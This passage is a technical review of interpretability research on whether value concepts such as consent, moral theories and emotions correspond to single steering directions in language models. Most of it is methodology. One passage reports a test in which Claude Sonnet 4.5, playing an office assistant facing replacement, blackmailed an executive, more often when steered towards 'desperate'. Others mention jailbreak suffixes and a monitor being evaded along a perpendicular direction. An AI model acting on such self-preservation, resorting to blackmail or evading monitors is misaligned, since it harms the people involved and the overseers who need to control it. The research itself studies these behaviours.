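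Two vectors can have the same effect on a model's output and still point in different directions. Suppose each activation has three components and the logits depend only on the first two. Then (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 2) have identical effects on the logits, though their cosine similarity is only 0.45. If the 2 is replaced with 10, the similarity falls to 0.10.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the null space is, or whether there is one. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every dimension of the activation. It has far more rows than columns, so it could have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice the null space is huge. They collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied appreciably, finding about 60 in Llama-3.1-8B, out of 4,096 dimensions, and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B,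 out of 2,048. They concluded that roughly 94% and 86% of the two spaces are null, though their own formula gives about 98% and 93%.

This estimate finds directions in which activations rarely vary, but the relevant directions are those that later layers ignore. The two may differ, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link. The sample is also too small, because 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions. If they used one activation per prompt, the method would have classified at least 95% of Llama's activation space as null regardless of the model's properties.

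### What the steering experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea by steering Llama and Qwen towards five traits: formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v as a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector perpendicular to v, steered with the sum on 100 new prompts, and used separate classifiers to score how strongly the text showed the trait. The gap between steering with v alone and steering with the sum, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They treated anything under 0.2 as negligible.

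Another experiment compared v with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet none of the differences in trait scores reached d = 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, but their trait scores differed by only d = 0.19.

These results could have come about without any null space. The perturbations may have been too small to matter. The random vectors had length one, and the paper never gives the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one would turn it by less than 6 degrees. The average gaps are also about what chance alone would produce, since two identical treatments with 100 prompts each would differ by about 0.11 on average.

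Venkatesh and Kurapath did match the lengths in a further test, which measured distances between logits instead of trait scores. Its results count against their explanation:

| Model | Shift in logits from adding v | Further shift from adding an equally long perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
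| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 |

A vector in the null space would barely shift the logits. In Qwen, the perpendicular vectors shifted them by 85 to 105% as much as v did across the five traits, and in Llama by 54 to 84%. Adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length, which Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but we would expect this from the distances alone. A random vector is roughly perpendicular to v, so replacing v with one moves the activation √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector does. Adding should therefore change the logits about 1/√2, or 0.71, times as much as replacing. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. Those for Llama were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, as we would expect if v has an unusually strong effect there and the perpendicular vectors behave like any others.

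The other problem is that a small difference between two vectors' effects is weak evidence that the vectors are equivalent unless both effects are large. If v barely changed a trait, almost any vector would appear equivalent to it. The paper plots trait scores at steering strengths from 0 to 3 but gives no effect size for v compared with no steering.

The comparison with principal components makes this worry worse. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing it reverses the first-order effect. If the components had strong effects on the traits, about half should have lowered them instead of raising them, unless Venkatesh and Kurapath chose the signs to match. About half of the ten comparisons should then have shown large differences. None did, which suggests that the vectors had weak effects at the strength tested.

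Their results weren't uniform either. In a separate test on prompts similar to those used to make the vectors, the gap reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers' scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so extra variance should make d smaller. A better experiment would first show that v strongly changes a trait, and then that v + w changes it equally when w is as long as v and comes from the null space of the actual Jacobian.

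### Factoring out the null space

Even if null spaces are as large as Venkatesh and Kurapath think, a steering vector could still be unique in the relevant sense. Any vector splits into a part inside the null space and a part perpendicular to it:

v = v_effective + v_null

Every vector equivalent to v has the same effective part. In the three-number example, (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 2) and (0.6, 0.8, 10) all have the effective part (0.6, 0.8, 0). The uniqueness test allows harmless redescription, and adding something that doesn't affect the output seems as harmless as changing a vector's length. So the argument shows that the raw vector isn't unique, but the effective part may be. Venkatesh and Kurapath's appendix describes the equivalent vectors as v plus the null space, which is a single well-defined set.

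J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on a story about surgery may affect one about a police search. Only vectors in the null space of J for every relevant prompt are safe to discard, and that common null space could be much smaller than the one for a single prompt.

Factoring out the null space also helps with an older dispute, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that some apparently successful interventions are illusions, because they combine a null-space direction that distinguishes the inputs with a normally dormant direction that affects the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly in the null space. Both points seem right, and we can often tell the cases apart by discarding the null part. If a consent vector is genuine, what remains should still separate consenting texts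 from coerced ones, which it should not do if the vector is an illusion. Parasite features can pass this check because the direction they read from may have real effects elsewhere in the model, so we still need the removal test for them.

### Storage and readout directions

A linear feature involves two vectors, and "direction" has so far referred to both as if they were one. The model adds a storage vector to the activation when the feature is present, and a later layer or a probe takes the dot product of the activation with a readout vector to measure the feature's strength. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the two vectors can be almost perpendicular.

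This is possible because a readout vector has to be orthogonal to the other features' storage vectors, which can turn it away from its own feature's storage vector. Suppose a model stores consent along (1, 0) and politeness along (0.8, 0.6). A readout of (1, −1.33) gives 1 for consent and 0 for politeness (0.8 − 0.8), so it measures consent without interference from politeness, but its cosine similarity with consent's storage vector is only 0.6. If the model stores politeness closer to consent, at (0.96, 0.28), the readout must become (1, −3.43) and the cosine similarity drops to 0.28.

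The readout vectors also get longer, from 1.67 to 3.57, and this explains why bounds on length rule out the strange cases. If a is the storage vector and b the readout vector, reading the feature correctly requires a · b = 1. Since a · b equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine similarity,

cosine similarity = 1 / (length of a × length of b)

If neither vector is longer than 1.1, the cosine similarity is at least 0.83, and if neither is longer than 1, the two directions must be the same. Garg and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for small reading errors.

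Their extreme example adds one long vector to every feature's storage vector and another to every feature's readout vector. If these added vectors are three times as long as each feature's own part, a feature's storage and readout directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while the storage directions of different features have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The model can still read each feature accurately if the space has enough dimensions. Two value concepts could therefore have very similar vectors without the model confusing them.

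A difference in means estimates the storage vector, provided the two sets of texts differ only in the concept, while a probe estimates a readout vector. The two can therefore have a low cosine similarity even when there is a single encoding. However, the choice of vector affects the removal test. In the first example above, a text with consent and no politeness is at (1, 0). Ablating the storage direction moves it to (0, 0). Ablating the readout direction moves it to (0.64, 0.48), which is 0.8 times the storage vector for politeness. The consent readout is now zero, but the information remains, and a later layer would register it as politeness. A researcher who removed only the probe's direction could wrongly conclude that the model stored consent in a second place.

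Uniqueness for a linear feature is therefore best understood as uniqueness of a pair of directions, one for reading the feature and one for writing it. Garg and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders also have separate weights for reading and writing each feature, and that this has caused confusion about which direction is the "true" one. Their theorems establish what is possible, but how far apart the two directions for consent are in any real model is an empirical question.

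### The non-linear representation dilemma

All these results assume linear readouts, but a value concept might be encoded nonlinearly. Allowing any readout creates a problem, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes for a method called causal abstraction.

The method starts with a hypothesis about how a model computes its answer, for example that it first computes whether a patient is free from pressure and then uses the result to classify consent as valid or invalid. A researcher learns an invertible mapping from the model's activations to the variables in the hypothesis. They take a story with valid consent, replace the value of the freedom variable with its value from a story involving coercion, map the result back to an activation and run the rest of the model. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now classify the consent as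 invalid. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task maps perfectly onto any network that solves it if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that no layer gives two inputs the same activation, and that every output is reachable from every layer. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. Because every text has its own activation, a complex enough mapping can work like a lookup table. It identifies the two texts involved in a swap and moves the activation to wherever the network will produce the required answer.

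Unrestricted mappings would make the uniqueness test impossible to pass for consent. A strict conjunction and a weighted sum of simpler features can agree on every all-or-nothing case, so such mappings could find both in the same network.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With nonlinear mappings, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

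If researchers allow only linear mappings, they may miss nonlinear encodings, and their finding that a concept is linear partly reflects their own restriction. But if they allow any mapping, they can find nearly any algorithm, so they learn nothing from finding one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend linear mappings when researchers have independent reason to think the features are linear.

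Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They grant that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some mapping exists, but a good explanation must also help us predict what the model will do with inputs we haven't tried. For example, if a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and we think the child does it by labelling each pair "same" or "different" and comparing the labels, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows as well as faces. A mapping that works like a lookup table doesn't let us make such predictions.

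Some evidence suggests that testing generalisation can identify the unique encoding of a value concept. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on another set. Their mappings did generalise to new examples of the same kind, so passing that easier test is not enough. For consent, the equivalent of testing on new names would be to fit a mapping on examples about surgery and test it on police searches and contracts.

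Researchers should therefore fix the permitted class of readouts before they look at the results. Otherwise they can keep adding flexibility until their preferred encoding appears. A useful control is to fit the same class of readouts to a network with random weights. If those readouts detect consent there just as well, the class is too permissive. Requiring only that readouts be linear is also too vague. The parasite features came from mappings that rotate the activation space and then apply an unrestricted linear map to two of its dimensions. Rotations alone were much less successful at producing them, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that under stricter conditions even a rotation can create one.

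## How well does a single direction capture a value concept?

The best evidence for single directions comes from studies that extract many of them with the same method and check that they work. In one such study, Scherbakov and colleagues extracted vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites from six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Many of the pairs are evaluative, including loyalty and betrayal, care and harm, and seven pairs under the heading "Boundaries & Consent".

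### Detection and steering across a thousand pairs

Scherbakov and colleagues made their vectors from stories, so they tested whether the vectors also worked on 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages of web text. For each side of each pair, they took the 128 texts with the strongest readings, marked the words where the reading peaked, and had another language model judge whether those words expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model family, and at least 1,025 of the 1,036 pairs had 16 or more. About half of all the selected texts contained a confirmed example, which is a good rate for concepts that are rare in ordinary text. But the test did not measure how many examples the vectors missed, or whether a neighbouring concept would have fitted the marked words equally well.

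For steering, they gave the three instruction-tuned models 24 neutral prompts per pair and pushed the answers towards each side in turn. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (c), for staying on the subject (i) and for fluency (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with a zero on any rating scores zero. A fluent, relevant answer that expresses the concept only weakly scores 1.5. With one layer and one strength for all pairs, the averages were 1.18 for Gemma, 1.24 for Qwen and 1.27 for Llama. An average of 1.24 could mean that 62% of answers were perfect and the rest scored zero, or that most were passable.

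Strong steering also damaged the text. At the highest strength, 47% of Qwen's answers became heavily repetitive when steered towards the second concept in a pair, compared with 2% of Gemma's. Still, the method is impressive because it works this often with only one sentence of human input per concept and no tuning for each concept.

A test with jailbreaks gives some evidence that the effects don't come only from disturbing the model. The researchers took harmful requests and added strings of apparently meaningless characters optimised to make the models comply. They then steered each model back along the five vectors whose readings had shifted most. This lowered the average harmfulness of Qwen's answers from 0.53 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random vectors of the same length lowered it only to 0.38. The effect was smaller in Llama and almost absent in Gemma, which had mostly resisted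 the attack anyway.

However, the ten largest shifts in Llama included "inclusive design" against "exclusive design" and "guilt" against "innocence", neither of which has much to do with a jailbreak. These vectors were probably responding to something broader than the concepts they are named after.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Models of 8 or 9 billion parameters are small. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text varied most. Emotions aren't values, but like values they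 come in degrees, are good or bad, and often go unnamed in the text that conveys them.

The vectors respond to meaning and not only to emotional words. In two otherwise identical messages, a user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was much more active in the later layers for the 8,000 mg dose.

The vectors also changed what the model did. In one test, the model chose between pairs of activities, and these choices determined an Elo rating for each activity. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the better a vector's activation predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with that vector changed them (r = 0.85). This agreement between prediction and steering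 is about the best evidence available that a vector represents something the model uses.

In another test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to zero.

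These effects are only partly specific to the concept being steered. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the vectors don't act only by making everything seem better or worse. But "happy", "loving" and "calm" all made the model more sycophantic, so that result alone can't identify which of the three was added.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that one emotion can have two directions. They generated dialogues in which the two speakers felt different things, and made separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. For the same emotion, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. Both sets had the same internal arrangement, with fear close to anxiety and far from joy, but they occupied different parts of the activation space. The results were the same whichever speaker was the assistant.

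Something similar may well be true of consent, which always involves someone who gives it and someone who receives it. A vector made from stories in which the patient speaks could miss the consent of a patient the surgeon is talking about.

### Why classification works before the direction settles

As an earlier section reported, vectors made from only 8 stories per side classify new stories fairly well, but two such vectors for the same concept have a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. A short calculation suggests that this low similarity is mostly due to sampling noise, rather than to each concept having several directions that each work.

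Suppose that each measured vector is the true difference v plus a random error e. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the errors are nearly perpendicular to v and to each other. If r is the squared length of e divided by the squared length of v, the cosine similarity between two independently made vectors is about

1 / (1 + r)

and r shrinks in proportion to the number of stories. Similarities of 0.39 to 0.47 imply that r is between 1.1 and 1.6, so with 8 stories the error is longer than the signal. With 128 stories, r should be 16 times smaller, which predicts similarities of 0.91 to 0.93. Scherbakov and colleagues measured exactly that.

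The same formula explains why the early vectors classify well. Each has a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + r) with the true direction, or 0.62 to 0.69, which is higher than the vectors' similarity to each other. The error is also spread over thousands of dimensions unrelated to the concept, so it adds noise to the scores of both groups of stories without favouring either.

Adding more stories reduces random error but doesn't remove the influence of whoever wrote them. Two language models each wrote half of the stories. A vector from one writer's stories classified the other's almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993, but the two writers' vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.87. This means that about a quarter of one vector's squared length (1 − 0.87²) lies outside the other's direction. With 500 stories per side from each writer, random error can explain very little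 of this difference. Two laboratories could therefore find different directions for loyalty, even if each direction is stable and accurate.

Values are among the hardest cases. Egoism against altruism, truthfulness against lying, and loyalty against betrayal were all in the slowest 5% of pairs to settle in every model. Both sides of these pairs use similar words, whereas most other pairs can be told apart by vocabulary alone. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached a median AUROC of 0.986 on the English stories, but only 0.72 for egoism against altruism and 0.83 for truthfulness against lying.

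High accuracy on the stories is therefore weak evidence that a vector tracks a concept. A better check is to remove the telltale words. For ten pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words with fillers such as "thing" and "place" and rebuilt the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals, so those eight originals didn't depend on a handful of words. The vector for "utilitarian push", from the trolley problem, had the lowest similarity, 0.78.

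### One direction per concept, or one per contrast?

Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a direction is defined by a pair of concepts, not by one concept alone. "Calm" against "anxious" and "calm" against "excited" are different contrasts, and the word "calm" doesn't determine which one a researcher should use. They criticise Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors on this ground. Those vectors were made by subtracting the average over 171 emotions, and because most of the emotions are negative, the average is too. The resulting vector for calm largely reflects a general direction from bad to good, and it would change if the list of emotions did. The stories for different emotions also had different plots, which can affect the vectors. Naming an opposite fixes the contrast, and using the same set-up for both stories in a pair keeps plot differences out.

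This rule is sensible, but it weakens the original claim. If the pair defines the direction, consent has no single direction, only one for each contrast, and two of these were perpendicular in the earlier toy model.

Contrasting a concept with its opposite also doesn't remove what neighbouring pairs have in common. In Qwen, the vector for warmth against coldness had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with empathy against indifference and 0.85 with care against harm, while its median similarity to all the other pairs was 0.16. The vectors are still distinguishable, since the gap between each vector and its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error. But measurably different vectors can still have the same effect on a model, and Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading may come from a nearby direction.

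### The competing-target test

One way to test whether a vector acts on the concept it is named after is to compare it with a vector for a rival concept. Xu and Sun (2026) did this for Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. Kantians judge an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarians judge it by the welfare it produces. Both may oppose deceiving a friend, the Kantian because deception treats a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. The theories differ mostly in their reasons, but their verdicts can also differ, for example when a lie would save a life.

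Xu and Sun recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B on 64 moral dilemmas, once with a neutral instruction to give a decision with reasons and once with an instruction that also defined a theory and told the model to apply it. The vector for that theory is the average difference between the two sets of activations. They then used the vectors to steer the models on eight new dilemmas. Another language model scored every response for both theories, whichever vector had produced it. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it. Dividing the total by six gives a score between 0 and 1.

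Write Y_K(v_U) for the Kantian score of a response steered with the utilitarian vector, and so on. The specificity of each vector is

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

and the test uses the average of the two. Suppose that each vector raises both scores by 0.3. Measured against unsteered responses, each looks like a success, because it raised the score for its own theory. But the specificity is zero, since the rival vector raised that score just as much.

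A Kantian vector could score higher than a random vector, the usual control, merely by making the model more theoretical. An instruction to apply Kantian ethics differs from a neutral instruction both by asking for a theory and by specifying which one. A vector made from the contrast includes both differences, while a random vector includes neither. The utilitarian vector also includes the request for a theory, so subtracting its effect from the Kantian vector's effect cancels that part, provided the request affects the score equally in both cases. If one vector is simply stronger than the other, averaging over the two theories removes most of the resulting bias.

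The test also needs a threshold, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Xu and Sun set it at 1/12, or half a point on the six-point scale. They counted a pair of vectors as non-specific only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on their specificity was below this threshold.

### What the test found

Telling a model which theory to use separated the two theories by 0.74 to 0.98. The vectors hardly separated them on the same scale. Every combination of vector strength and construction method fell below the threshold in all three models, and the highest upper limit was 0.05. The result held for the main type of vector on 24 further dilemmas.

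In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian ethics. Naming Kantian ethics in the instruction raised the Kantian score to 1.00 and lowered the utilitarian score to 0. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83.

The vectors in that example were short, at most a sixth to a half as long as the shift that the instruction itself causes, and they often had very little effect. In Qwen, 59% of the paired responses at the lower strength were identical word for word, mostly because neither vector had changed the unsteered answer. Any two vectors that have no effect will produce the same response, so those matches are weak evidence that the vectors are interchangeable. The null-space experiments discussed earlier had the same problem.

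The stronger doses are therefore more informative. Xu and Sun also applied the vectors at the full length of the instruction's average shift and at twice that length, and ran the same test on vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone:

| Separation between the two targets | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories, by instruction | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Theories, by vector at full length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
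| Theories, by vector at twice the length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tones, by instruction | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tones, by vector at full length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tones, by vector at twice the length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At twice the length, calling the theories "interchangeable" is slightly too strong. OLMo's specificity was above 1/12, and the results for Llama and Qwen were too uncertain to rule out that value. But in OLMo both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, with the Kantian one only lowering it further, and the quality of the text suffered. Even there, the vectors had only about a sixth of the instruction's effect.

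The tone vectors clearly separate at that length, so a steering vector can pass this test. But the gap between tones and theories is smaller than it appears in the table. The tone vectors came from instructions that only name a tone, while the theory vectors in the table came from longer instructions that include a definition. Vectors from instructions that only name a theory reached 0.03, 0.12 and 0.08 at full length in the three models, slightly below the 0.05, 0.17 and 0.11 for tone.

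The scoring is another weak point, because two evaluators from different model families gave only loosely correlated scores (0.22 to 0.34) for how Kantian a response was. However, the second evaluator's scores led to the same conclusion in every comparison it rescored from the main experiment, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of evaluator.

### What the two vectors share

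Any two vectors split exactly into a shared component and a specific one:

s = (v_K + v_U) / 2

d = (v_K − v_U) / 2

so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. If the vectors have equal length and cosine similarity c, the specific component has a fraction (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had similarities of 0.85 to 0.90, which gives 5 to 8%. Everything that makes the Kantian vector Kantian and not utilitarian is in that small remainder. For the two tones, the similarity was between 0.2 and 0.5, so the specific component has 25 to 40%.

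The large shared component seems to represent a request to apply some theory, regardless of which one. It points in nearly the same direction as the shift caused by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework, and is much less aligned with the shift caused by a filler paragraph as long as the definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics and two kinds of social contract theory also share it. The component is not very specific to ethics, since instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective have a shared component whose cosine similarity with the ethical one is about 0.7.

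When Xu and Sun added the shared component alone, responses became more Kantian in every model, but the effect was clearly larger than that of a random vector of the same length only in OLMo. Steering with the "utilitarian" vector could therefore make answers slightly more Kantian.

### What other edits recover

Used alone at its natural length, the specific component recovered about a tenth of the separation that instructions achieve. A random vector as long as the full theory vectors did at least as well, because any disturbance of that size lowers the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Longer versions of the component recovered between a quarter and four tenths before the text deteriorated, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors of similar length. So a direction that distinguishes the two theories exists and affects the output, though far less than a sentence of instruction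 does.

One possible explanation is that a vector averaged over many dilemmas fits no single dilemma well. Xu and Sun tested this by making a separate vector for each test dilemma from the model's own activations under the relevant instructions, but these did no better than the averaged ones. Adding vectors at three layers at once didn't help either.

In a further experiment, Xu and Sun replaced the full activation of the neutral prompt's last token, at every layer, with the activation at the same position under the Kantian or utilitarian instruction. The model's next-token prediction then matched the instructed model's exactly. But the complete response still recovered at most a tenth of the separation, and the two theories' replacements often produced identical text. Apparently the model keeps drawing on the instruction's words as it writes, and no single position contains a summary that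 could replace them.

Even an exact copy of the model's own state at that position fails to bring out the theory, so a vector's failure there is poor evidence that the theory has no direction of its own. The failure is much better evidence about control, because it suggests that adding a "Kantian" vector will not produce Kantian answers.

### Thirteen models and six moral systems

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, found a similar pattern on a larger scale, across six moral systems and 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own geometrically distinguishable direction. Yet when the researchers intervened on the models, one system's direction could substitute for another's, though not equally well for every target. All of the directions lay in a small shared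 subspace, which the researchers interpret as representing endorsement, or roughly whether the model approves of an act. Base models already had this subspace, and supervised fine-tuning reshaped it.

The geometric differences should be interpreted with some caution, because *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) found that probes for ethical frameworks partly track the surface features of benchmark templates. The substitution result is harder to dismiss. Xu and Sun describe the workshop study's directions as coming from contrasts between moral systems, which should cancel out the effect of a general request for a theory. If the directions are still interchangeable, they must have something else in common, and approval is a plausible candidate. The study also notes that a defence that monitors one moral direction will miss an attack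 along a perpendicular direction in the same subspace.

### How a defender of single directions can reply

A defender of single directions can say that Xu and Sun tested badly made vectors. Xu and Sun contrasted each theory with a neutral instruction, whereas Scherbakov and colleagues would contrast it with a named opposite. A Kantian-against-utilitarian vector made that way is the specific component d, which had some effect at higher doses. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) takes this approach further. Its method looks for the layers where the pathways for utilitarian and deontological reasoning diverge, finds a pair of directions there that distinguish the two, and moves the activation within the plane they span until it matches the mixture a user has asked for. But this method uses two directions, and Xu and Sun point out that its evaluation is based on which theory a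 response names, so it can't show whether both theories became more prominent at once.

A moral theory is also arguably an unusual target, because applying one means constructing a certain kind of argument over several sentences, and the model seems to need the instruction in its context to do it. Tone is simpler, and tone vectors passed the test. Harm may be more like tone. Consent could resemble either one, because people ordinarily judge it by degree, but it depends on conditions that a model has to check one by one.

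A vector could detect coercion accurately and still be a poor tool for changing what a model writes about it. This difference between reading and steering is the most important objection for monitoring, but similar vectors also cause problems for reading, as the "inclusive design" vector's response to jailbreaks suggests.

None of these replies shows that the 1,036 story vectors are specific. The steering scores of 1.18 to 1.27 measure only how well an answer expressed its intended concept, and the judge did not rate how well it expressed neighbouring concepts. Warmth and empathy have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so by the formula above their specific component is about 3% of their squared length, less than for the two moral theories. Warmth and empathy don't compete as the theories do, so some overlap in their effects would be legitimate. Showing that one of these vectors controls warmth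 in particular would still require comparing it with its neighbours.

For consent, the test would need at least three vectors. The first could come from stories contrasting free and coerced agreement, the second from stories contrasting informed and deceived agreement, and the third from stories contrasting fair and unfair treatment where consent is not at issue. The researcher would steer a model with each vector as it continues an ambiguous story about a patient, then score how free, informed and fair the situation is in each continuation. If a single direction represents consent, the first two vectors should be interchangeable, but not with the third. If all three have the same effects, their shared direction is something like general approval. If each vector changes only its own score, the model is handling the conditions of consent separately.

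## Do different values share one axis or occupy separate dimensions?

The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90, so most of each vector was shared. If other values overlap as much, care, loyalty and consent might all lie on a single axis, running from bad to good or from everyday matters to moral ones. Researchers have tested this by extracting vectors for whole families of values and comparing the angles between them.

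### Three patterns

Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three patterns that the directions of several values could form:

- Collapse: all the directions point nearly the same way, with a mean cosine similarity close to 1. The model registers that a text is morally loaded but hardly which value is at stake.
- Isolation: the directions are perpendicular, with a mean cosine close to 0. The model has a separate slot for each value, and nothing relates the slots.
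- Integration: the directions are distinct but have a component in common, so the mean cosine lies somewhere in between.

The definition of integration also requires the angles between the directions to reflect relationships known from moral psychology. Reblitz-Richardson's own data did not support this, so "separate directions with a shared component" is a safer description.

### Six moral foundations in a small model

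Most of this work relies on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one per foundation, to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones using the activations of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers. Each probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on only 16 test sentences.

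At layer 7, the cosine similarities between the six directions ranged from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority), with a mean of 0.26. The mean stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 in every layer where the directions were reasonably stable. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave 0.19 to 0.24, and a model with a different architecture gave 0.22 to 0.29. All three models come from the same developer and were trained on similar text.

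A mean cosine of 0.26 is clearly above chance, but the moral probes might overlap only because each contrasts something striking with something bland. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. These also reached perfect accuracy, but their mean cosine was only 0.013, so the method doesn't always produce a shared component.

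The overlap also develops during training. In the untrained network, the probes performed at chance and the mean cosine was 0.06. The mean cosine peaked at 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, while probe accuracy barely changed. So the model seems to learn what the foundations share early in training, then separate them slightly.

### How comparison texts create a shared component

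The non-moral control worked because every concept had its own neutral sentences. Suppose instead that two concepts share one neutral set. Let their average activations be a₁ and a₂ and the neutral average be n, and suppose that all three are perpendicular and have length one. The concept vectors are a₁ − n and a₂ − n. Their dot product is n · n = 1 and each has length √2, so

cosine similarity = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

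even though the concepts have nothing in common. With separate, perpendicular neutral averages the result would be 0.

Reblitz-Richardson produced this effect deliberately by contrasting six non-moral concepts with a single pool of 40 neutral statements. The mean cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations. A mean cosine between value vectors is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what each value was compared with.

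This also weakens one of the paper's replications. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and validated, and again found positive cosines between foundations, from 0.42 to 0.62. But these directions were all computed against the same neutral baseline, which could produce cosines of that size without any moral component.

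More worryingly, the two sets of texts gave different directions for the same foundation. The cosine between the direction from the psychologists' scenarios and the one from Reblitz-Richardson's sentences ranged from only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty), while probes for *different* foundations in that model averaged 0.19 to 0.24. Random error must explain part of this, since there were just five scenarios per foundation. Still, you couldn't tell from these cosines that the two "care" vectors were meant to represent the same thing.

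The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't adequately control for emotion. Moral sentences often carry an emotional charge that their neutral counterparts lack. Sentiment was among the six non-moral concepts, but the other five, such as tense and number, carry little emotion, so the six could not share an emotional component. A better control, which Reblitz-Richardson describes but did not run, would use several emotional but non-moral concepts, each with its own neutral sentences. If grief, delight and fear of heights also had a mean cosine of about 0.26, the component the moral concepts share would probably be emotional charge.

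### Why "five dimensions" proves little

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions" at every layer, but this is almost no evidence that the values are separate. The measure subtracts the average of the six directions and counts how many principal components cover 90% of the remaining variation. After that subtraction, six directions can span at most five dimensions. Six random directions also reach this maximum, as did the six directions in the untrained network.

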